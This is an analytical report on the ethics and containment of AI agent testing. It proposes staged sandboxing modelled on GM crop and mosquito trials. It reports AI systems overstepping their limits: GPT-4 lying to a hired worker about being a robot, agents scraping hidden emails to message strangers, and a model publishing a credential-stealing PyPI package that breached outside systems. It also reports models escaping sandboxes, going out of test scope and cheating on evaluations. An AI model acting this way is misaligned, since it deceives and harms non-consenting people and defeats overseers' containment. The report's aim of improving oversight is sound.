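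Moderators can't give informed consent for four million members, but they can decide whether an experiment may take place in their forum. They could also have posted a notice that some accounts would be AI for the next few months, so that members who disliked the idea could stay away or ask to be excluded.

### A hired worker and unwanted thanks

The CAPTCHA test of GPT-4 in early 2023 affected only one outsider, as far as anyone has reported. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, and contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) recounts that the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up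 an excuse and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

The testers planned the contact with the worker. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critic's reading of ARC's own file on the test, found that they had given the model a debit card with $250 on it and asked it to get a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The test was a release in a small way because the worker hadn't agreed to take part.

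The worker agreed to do a quick, harmless job, but was lied to when they asked the one question they needed answered to make an informed decision. The testers could have given the model the same opportunity to lie by recruiting workers for a study of online hiring, telling them that some of what they heard might be untrue, and explaining everything afterwards.

AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, gives a group of agents their own computers, email accounts and internet access, and lets the public watch. On 22 December 2025, Sage gave ten of them a week to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could. According to the kickoff message in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, so an agent could score only by getting a stranger to write back.

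The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, mostly to software developers and teachers. Claude Opus 4.5 found some of the addresses by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email even if their profile hides it. People who hide their email have already taken a step to avoid being contacted. Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, was furious when the agent thanked him on Christmas Day. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop" to the email he received.

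In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) objected to letting agents email strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the agents had emailed few people until recently, and that they need to interact with the real world for people to learn how well they do real tasks. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that he should probably have changed the prompt sooner. By 26 December, the agents had instructions not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first and not to post changes or comments on GitHub.

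Binksmith was probably right about the time. If 300 people spent two minutes each, they spent ten hours in total. But most of the anger seems to have been about somebody letting a machine email them when no person had decided that they in particular should hear from it.

His claim that the problem was new is weaker. A month earlier, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* had described about 300 emails that the agents tried to send to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or inventions, and many never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses. The organisers could have required approval for outgoing messages then. Their new instruction also couldn't stop the agents from sending email, since an agent with a browser could still open a free email account, as Willison noted.

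### Fifteen systems with unknown owners

Everyone in those cases could have been asked for their consent. The harder case is the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, which 15 outside systems installed and ran within about an hour. A tester who wanted to run that test deliberately could not have listed the 15 owners beforehand, because they became involved only when their machines fetched the package.

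In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student in Hamburg, ran a similar experiment. He published packages whose names were misspellings of popular ones, and more than 17,000 computers ran his code, which sent back some details about each machine and warned the user about the mistake. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan used a trick much like Mythos 5's, publishing packages under names that companies used internally. His code reported only enough to identify the machine. He targeted only companies that had permitted testing, through bug bounties or private agreements, and they paid him more than $130,000.

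Birsan's approach works if the tester knows whose systems will look for a given package name. Mythos 5 took the name for its package from a fictional company's instructions, so no real company should have been looking for it. At least some of the machines that installed the package presumably did so because they install almost every new package.

An owner's own choices might stand in for consent. Anthropic reported that at least one of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. Such a company expects malware and has, in effect, volunteered to run it. This is the best substitute for consent in this case, but it works only for owners of that kind. It might cover running the package inside the scanner, but it can't cover the model taking credentials from the scanner and using them to get into the company's database. Nobody could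 know before publication whose machines would install the package, and a student with the wrong line in a setup file could have run it as easily as a scanner.

The owners might have agreed if asked, since the results are so useful for safety. Such hypothetical consent is reasonable for a single probe from a scanner, which hardly anyone minds, but it becomes much less plausible as the number of strangers and the size of the intrusion grow. Even if each of the 15 owners independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, which seems very generous for a program that steals passwords, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

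The registry might consent on behalf of its users, as the mosquito board did for the Keys, but PyPI's operators don't own the machines that download from it, even though they can decide what goes on it. They also have no electorate. Mosquitoes stay fairly close to where they hatch, so people could at least debate which residents should vote, but the people who might install a Python package live all over the world, and the group changes by the hour.

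Advance notice wouldn't solve the problem either. A warning not to install a particular package would reach few of the automated systems in time, and if it reached all of them, the test would have nothing to measure.

Regulators routinely permit field trials that expose people to risks they haven't accepted. In doing so, they replace consent with a judgement that the risk is small and worth taking. They might permit a harmless package that only counted its installations, if the package identified itself and the registry agreed. The risk from a package built to steal credentials from whoever runs it can't be small enough, because the code is designed to do harm.

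Nothing adequately replaces consent here, so a tester shouldn't run the test on the public registry. The tester can instead run a private copy of the registry and enrol machines whose owners have agreed, including real scanners from security companies that want to know whether theirs would leak. The agent can publish anything on that copy. The tester loses little knowledge this way, because the setup excludes only unknown bystanders, whom the test didn't need to measure.

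### After unplanned contact

Accidents will still expose people who never agreed to the test. The tester then owes them a response that can give them back some control, though it can't amount to consent after the fact.

Companies whose systems are breached need to hear about it quickly, partly because they may have legal duties of their own. Under the EU's data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to tell its regulator, and it may also have to tell the people affected. It can't do either while only a tester in another country knows about the breach. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the people whose email addresses the model downloaded were customers of the company it attacked, so notice could reach them only through that company.

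A message claiming that an AI model broke into your servers last April looks like a scam, which may be one reason testers can't always get through to the servers' owners. A national cybersecurity agency could pass on the message or vouch for it. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day it found its incident, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

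If the tester doesn't know who was affected, the notice has to be public and specific enough for people to recognise themselves. Anthropic gave PyPI technical details that would help identify the package, but didn't name the package in its July announcement. Corgea (2026), a security company, used public records to identify a likely candidate, but warned that the match was unconfirmed. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reported that another firm, StepSecurity, had announced that it was not the company whose database the model had entered, and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Anthropic later published the transcript of the run. Keeping victims anonymous protects them, but omitting the name of a package that the registry has already removed mostly makes it harder for owners to search their logs.

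People an agent deceived should also learn that the person they dealt with didn't exist. IEEE S&P listed the lack of such an explanation among the Linux study's faults.

Cleaning up after a test can also require consent. A tester can delete accounts and packages that its agent created, but logging back into a stranger's server to remove a script the agent left there would be a second intrusion. The server's owner has to remove the script or let the tester do it. The tester should give the owner a complete list of what the agent changed and assume that any credentials the agent saw need replacing.

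The owner will want the tester to delete copied data, while investigators, and perhaps the owner's lawyers, will want a record of what the agent took. A sensible compromise is for the tester to restrict access to the data immediately, give the owner the part of the transcript that concerns its systems, and delete the data when the owner agrees. The owner shouldn't have to rely on the tester's summary, because a tester's explanation can change. Anthropic's account of why its models acted as they did changed considerably between July and September.

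Neither AISI's public account nor Anthropic's July post mentions compensating anyone, although both describe help with the clean-up. Suing is rarely practical for small losses, and a private claim under the American hacking law usually requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year. An open-source maintainer who spent ten hours dealing with an agent's fake contributors would have lost $1,000 at $100 an hour. An AI developer could easily afford that, and could offer a fixed hourly rate so that nobody has to prove what their time was worth.

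Outsiders shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, even though a partner had built the tests. The same approach would work for compensation, with the developer paying first and settling with its partner later. The payment shouldn't depend on the recipient keeping quiet, since other people may need to check whether the same agent reached them.

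## How could containment be loosened in stages?

An owner deciding whether to let an agent attack a live system needs evidence of what the agent is likely to do, and so does a reviewer. The safest way to get it is to run the agent behind stronger barriers first and look closely at what it tries. Biosafety regulators have worked this way for decades, with mixed results.

### The step-by-step principle

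The preamble to the European Union's release directive sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers should gradually reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of its release, taking each step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that it is safe. An organism also needs satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect before it can go on the market.

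A developer can make a test larger without loosening its containment, or remove the containment while keeping the test small. Changing scale and containment one at a time makes a bad result easier to explain.

The step-by-step principle has limited legal force because it appears only in the preamble. *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (Von Kries and Winter, 2011) concluded that it isn't a separate condition for approval in EU law, though it helps authorities interpret the existing conditions. Austria, however, made it binding. China's 2001 rules name three stages of field testing and require a report on each before the next begins. Von Kries and Winter still thought China less cautious than the EU, because its rules were vague about what a developer had to show to move to the next stage.

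Developers often ask to skip a test because nobody noticed any harm at an earlier step. Von Kries and Winter would accept this only if the earlier step had tested for the harm in question. A trial in which nobody looked for pollen beyond the fence can't show that the pollen stayed inside. They would accept evidence from other studies only if those studies used the same modified organism under similar conditions, and they found that applicants often ignored these requirements. They also found a gap in the law, which lets authorities refuse a step when information is missing but doesn't let them order a test at one step purely to prepare for the next.

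AISI relied on its experience with weaker models, which would have failed on both counts because it had no monitoring designed to show whether those models had approached strangers. In August, AISI was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Mosquitoes in four phases

The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) applies the same idea in four phases. GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* explains the early ones. Phase 1 takes place indoors, in laboratories and small cages. Mosquitoes with the intended biological traits can move to phase 2, in large outdoor cages or in places where geography limits their spread, such as an island. Phase 3 consists of increasingly large open releases, which show whether the mosquitoes reduce the wild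 population or the disease. In phase 4, health authorities use the mosquitoes routinely and continue to watch for problems.

Sri Lanka's *Draft Guidelines for testing of GM mosquitoes* (2020) requires satisfactory evidence of both efficacy and safety before each transition between stages. A safe but ineffective mosquito therefore stays indoors, since releasing it would expose people to some risk for no benefit. Agent testers could easily adopt the efficacy condition. Until someone has shown that a task is solvable and its score is meaningful, the test shouldn't have access to live systems.

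The World Health Organization also gives two reasons for realistic testing. Some of the data that regulators need can come only from trials in natural conditions, and waiting has its own risks because people keep dying of malaria in the meantime. It concludes that regulators should weigh the risks of both testing and waiting, but it still recommends the phases.

With gene drives, the biggest safety decision comes at the end of indoor testing, before the first outdoor cage, because a few escaped mosquitoes carrying a strong drive could in principle spread it through a wild population. For a strong hacking agent, the equivalent decision comes before the first live connection of any kind, because after that a mistake can affect anyone, not only the tester's own machines.

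### Barriers that fail for different reasons

In 2015 a large group of gene drive researchers recommended in *Science* that laboratories combine several stringent kinds of confinement where possible, and described four kinds. Physical barriers include cages and locked rooms. Ecological confinement means working in a place where escapees could not survive or find mates, such as a cold country for tropical mosquitoes. Reproductive confinement uses a laboratory strain that cannot breed with wild relatives. Molecular confinement splits the drive into parts that don't spread together.

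The advice is to combine *kinds* of barrier because two similar barriers often fail together. A careless technician can leave two doors open as easily as one, but a cold winter kills escaped tropical mosquitoes however careless the technician was. If two barriers fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both fail with probability p₁p₂. If some shared cause also defeats both at once with probability c, the total is roughly

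c + p₁p₂

If two barriers each fail independently one time in 100, both will fail one time in 10,000. If a shared cause also defeats both one time in 1,000, the total chance of both failing is about 11 times higher. A third barrier vulnerable to the same cause would hardly help.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. Other layers might have existed in theory, but they shared a cause of failure. Anthropic believed the tests had no internet access, which probably explains why its prompts set no clear limits and why nobody was watching for outside traffic.

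An agent tester can combine a block on outgoing connections with a separate monitor, credentials with very limited access, and simulated data that is worthless outside the test. These layers fail for different reasons, although a very capable agent might try to defeat all of them at once. The layers also need testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own containment, and that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training.

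### What escaped from confined field trials

Bayer CropScience and its predecessor grew Liberty Link 601, a rice that tolerates a weedkiller, in field trials between 1998 and 2001, without approval to sell it. In August 2006, USDA announced that traces of it had turned up in ordinary American long-grain rice. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), regulators saw no danger to health, but several countries refused American rice, which put a $1.3 billion export market at risk. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. USDA's investigators never established how the rice got out, so it remains unclear which barrier failed.

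The company ProdiGene had a more ordinary failure. In 2001, it grew maize in Nebraska that produced a vaccine protein for pigs. In 2002, stray maize plants came up in the same field among soybeans meant for food and feed. ProdiGene was supposed to remove them all but left some, and the harvest was mixed with about 500,000 bushels of soybeans at a grain store. Government inspectors had seen the maize, and USDA quarantined the soybeans before anyone ate them. ProdiGene paid a $250,000 penalty and about $3 million to buy and destroy the soybeans. That year, USDA had also ordered it to destroy 155 acres of maize near another of its sites, in Iowa.

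Distance was the weak barrier for creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass that the Scotts Company had modified to tolerate a weedkiller. In 2003, EPA scientists placed ordinary bentgrass plants at various distances from fields of the modified grass in central Oregon and then tested their seeds. Most cross-pollination was within 2 km, but the scientists found the gene in the offspring of these plants as far as 21 km away, and in the offspring of grasses already growing in the area as far as 14 km away. Scotts paid a civil penalty in 2007 for breaking the rules on its bentgrass trials, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). In 2010, years after the trials nearby, people found the grass growing wild along canals on the Oregon-Idaho border.

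GAO counted six known unauthorised releases into the food and feed supply, or into crops meant for it, between 2000 and 2008. The Congressional Research Service reported about 16 "major events" since 1995, but that category is looser and even includes a court ruling about alfalfa. Six is small compared with the thousands of field trials since 1987, and GAO found no evidence that any of the six releases had harmed people or animals.

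However, GAO could not say how many releases into the wider environment had occurred. USDA lacked the resources to inspect every site, and developers reported most of the known violations. The count therefore depends heavily on developers looking for escapes and reporting them. Eight years later, GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) still called on USDA to improve its oversight.

How quickly people noticed an escape seems to have depended mainly on whether anyone was looking outside the boundary. The EPA scientists set out their test plants in advance, so they found the pollen within months. In Nebraska, inspectors knew which field to check and what kind of plant didn't belong there. The rice spread unnoticed for years because mills had little reason to test for a variety that nobody sold.

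An agent tester can do something similar to what the EPA scientists did by setting up a few websites and accounts of its own that look as if they belong to strangers. If an agent touches one, the tester learns straight away that the agent would probably have touched a real one, and nobody gets hurt.

### Five stages for an agent

The sequence below is this report's own combination of the directive's rule about earlier steps, the WHO's requirement for evidence of both usefulness and safety, and controls that AI testers introduced in 2026. No regulator or developer has adopted it. Under the three-way rule based on an agent's reach, testing in the simulation or on the copied websites counts as contained, testing limited to the permitted list or the consenting targets counts as confined, and testing with open access counts as a release.

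| Stage | Entry condition | Monitoring | Stopping rule | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed simulation | Outside connections fail when the tester tries them, and somebody has shown that the task is solvable | An automated live monitor that knows the test's scope | Any attempt to cross the boundary ends the run | Rebuild the environment from a saved copy |
| Recorded or copied websites | The simulation gives a useful score, and the copies load nothing from the originals | The same monitor, plus a record of everything the agent tries to send | An attack on a simulated outsider ends the run and rules out live access for now | Restore each site's database |
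| Short list of permitted destinations | The agent left simulated outsiders alone when it had a chance and a motive to involve them, and the gate to the internet survived a serious attack | A live monitor and a traffic log that the agent can't alter | The gate blocks any other destination or attempt to write, and a person stops all runs | Revoke credentials and tell owners about unusual traffic |
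| Consenting live targets | Every owner has agreed in writing, and the agent kept to its permitted list | Staff of both the tester and the owner watch live | Either side can stop the test at any moment | Remove accounts, replace credentials and give the owner a full list of changes |
| Open access | The tester has named a measurement that the other stages get wrong, and an outside reviewer has approved the test | People watch every run, and read the first small batch in full before starting more | One action against an outsider stops every run | Tell the people affected, remove what the agent left and publish a summary |

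Most tests would never need a live connection. Testers would move to the later stages only for questions they couldn't answer well in a sealed range.

The most important evidence comes from the copied websites. These should include opportunities that might tempt an agent to involve outsiders, such as a poorly protected account belonging to a company outside the test's scope, or a volunteer who could be persuaded to accept a code change. A clean record is very weak evidence if the agent never had such an opportunity.

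If a tester sees no stray actions in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs. Agents that stray often take far fewer runs to catch. Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, and at that rate 20 simulated runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs. At that rate, 20 runs would have had only a 44% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would have taken about 100 runs.

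That calculation assumes that agents behave the same way in a simulation as on the real internet, which is doubtful, since an agent that recognises a simulation may behave worse or better there. But simulations can reveal behaviour that would be dangerous on the real internet. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in something that other people will install, which is roughly what Mythos 5 had tried to do to a real project in July. Under the sequence above, Astra would not get live connections until its developer had dealt with the behaviour.

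The order of the two middle stages is debatable. Someone who cares most about fairness might put the consenting company first, because its people have accepted a much rougher test, while the owners of websites on a permitted list may not have agreed to anything. The table puts the permitted list before the consenting company because an agent that can only fetch public files can do far less damage.

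The directive's point about scale becomes very useful with open access. If AISI had run Mythos 5 ten times, stopped, and read all ten transcripts, it would have had about a 90% chance of seeing a bad run before starting the rest. Reading ten long transcripts takes time, but AISI later had to review all 122 runs anyway.

The tester should stop every run in the test, not just one, because AISI's agents had found and used what other agents left behind. The tester should then go back to the copied websites, try to reproduce the behaviour there, and move forward again only after making a change that stops it. The European Union's directive offers a model for clean-up. When a release goes ahead without approval, the government concerned must ensure that it ends, start remedial work if necessary, and inform the public and other member states.

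A new model would start again at the sealed simulation, because a clean record applies only to the model that earned it. Repeating the early stages would be fairly quick, since the simulation and the copied sites are largely automatic and reusable. The stages with people watching cost much more, but few tests need them.

### What testers have changed since August 2026

On 31 August Anthropic published conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and it follows them itself. The conditions don't apply to customers who use its ordinary, safeguarded models.

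By default, these tests now run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the tester must verify this isolation before every evaluation. The tester must also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and must confirm that the task is solvable in principle. A monitor is given the scope of the test and follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

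The prompt must also state the scope, and Anthropic wants it written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access", an open sandbox makes that statement false, and the model then has a reason to think that whatever it reaches is part of the test.

These conditions closely resemble the entry conditions for a sealed simulation, and most would have helped in the Irregular tests. They require much less of tests that need the internet. For those tests, Anthropic and the tester have to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic doesn't define "reliably", and nobody outside the two organisations has to agree. The conditions also don't require a tester to try copied websites or consenting targets first.

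AISI's changes, including its tighter rules on internet access, follow a similar pattern. AISI also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its remit, and to limit in advance how far it could get. In October, AISI described the changes as the first phase of its work. Its new network controls are meant to keep testing as realistic as possible, so AISI may well end up with something like a permitted list.

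OpenAI has gone furthest towards sealing everything. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's own post also covers evaluation and describes building an "offline world" for its models to work in, the same basic idea as the copied websites.

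OpenAI has also staged its training by scale. It stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This applies the step-by-step principle to training, although OpenAI alone decided when it had enough evidence.

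OpenAI and Anthropic have different stopping rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm, or the process stops. Anthropic's internal system blocks a flagged action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. Half an hour may be fine for a sealed environment, where the agent can't hurt anyone, but it is too long for a live connection, because 15 outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in under an hour. Blocking first will interrupt some innocent runs, but the tester can repeat those.

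Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, advises testers to use credentials that expire quickly and that they can revoke immediately, so that any credentials an agent takes soon stop working.

### The dispute over realism

Irregular defends internet access in some tests on the grounds that real attackers have it. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" (reprinted in Claims Journal as *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026). Irregular has an interest in defending its methods, but AISI gave much the same reason for its own open tests.

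In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), security experts say the strongest hacking models may need completely isolated environments, because OpenAI's agents got past ordinary network restrictions. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run its agents with no network sandboxing. According to Claims Journal, companies have tested malicious software in sealed sandboxes for a generation.

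The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree mostly about how much a test loses without a live connection. Lahav and others suggest *controlled* access for *certain* models, which a permitted list or a consenting target could provide. Few people seem to argue that an agent with its safeguards off should be free to write to anyone on the internet.

The best way to measure how much internet access helps an agent would be to give it the same hacking tasks with and without that access. Less direct comparisons suggest that outside information can make a large difference. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known software flaws. It exploited 87% of them when it had the public description of each flaw and 7% when it didn't. An agent tested without such descriptions would look far weaker than it is. But the descriptions are short, so a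 tester can copy them into the sandbox instead of giving the agent internet access.

How much internet access helps depends on the agent. In OpenAI's first results on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, browsing raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.6% to 1.9%, while Deep Research, an OpenAI system trained to search the web, scored about 52%. BrowseComp was designed to require searching, and hacking is a different skill, so these scores don't directly predict how much internet access would help with hacking. But they suggest that the gap between sealed and open tests could grow as agents get better at using the internet.

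Internet access can also make scores too high. An agent may find a published solution to its task and copy it, in which case its score is a poor measure of what it could do to a new target. AISI found some form of cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A sealed test can also underestimate an agent for reasons unrelated to the internet. AISI and Irregular found that recent models succeed more often when they have a larger allowance of text to work with. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do might therefore learn a good deal by letting it work longer in a sealed range.

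Realism matters less when the result of a sealed test is already alarming. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test establishes a lower bound on an agent's abilities. If an agent takes over a realistic company network in a simulation, it has that ability, and the developer should apply strong protections whether or not the agent would do better online. An open test could change the decision only when the agent fails the sealed test or falls just short of the level that would trigger stronger protections.

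In that situation, if testers underestimate the model, the developer might release it with weak safeguards, and criminals would then discover the capabilities the testers had missed. The people and companies they attacked would bear most of the harm, though they had no more say than the strangers in an open test. This is the best argument for realistic testing, because avoiding a small risk to a few outsiders now could leave many more exposed later.

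Suppose, for illustration, that an open test has a 1% chance of revealing a dangerous ability that a sealed test would miss, and that catching it would prevent $100 million of harm. The open test's expected benefit is then $1 million. If it also has an 8% chance of doing $1 million of damage to outsiders, its expected harm is $80,000, so it looks worthwhile. But if copied websites, an allowlist and consenting targets would together have caught the ability in 95% of those cases, the open test adds only $50,000 of expected benefit for the same $80,000 of expected harm. The case for open access therefore depends on how much it reveals after testers have tried everything short of it, which they could measure by recording how scores change from one stage to the next.

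The developer can also allow for the uncertainty by assuming that the model is somewhat more capable than its sealed score suggests. OpenAI did something like this when it tightened its controls based on preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. A safety margin has drawbacks too, because the company may release a model later than necessary, and the model may refuse to help legitimate security researchers with useful work. But those drawbacks mostly affect the developer and its customers, who have something to gain from the model.
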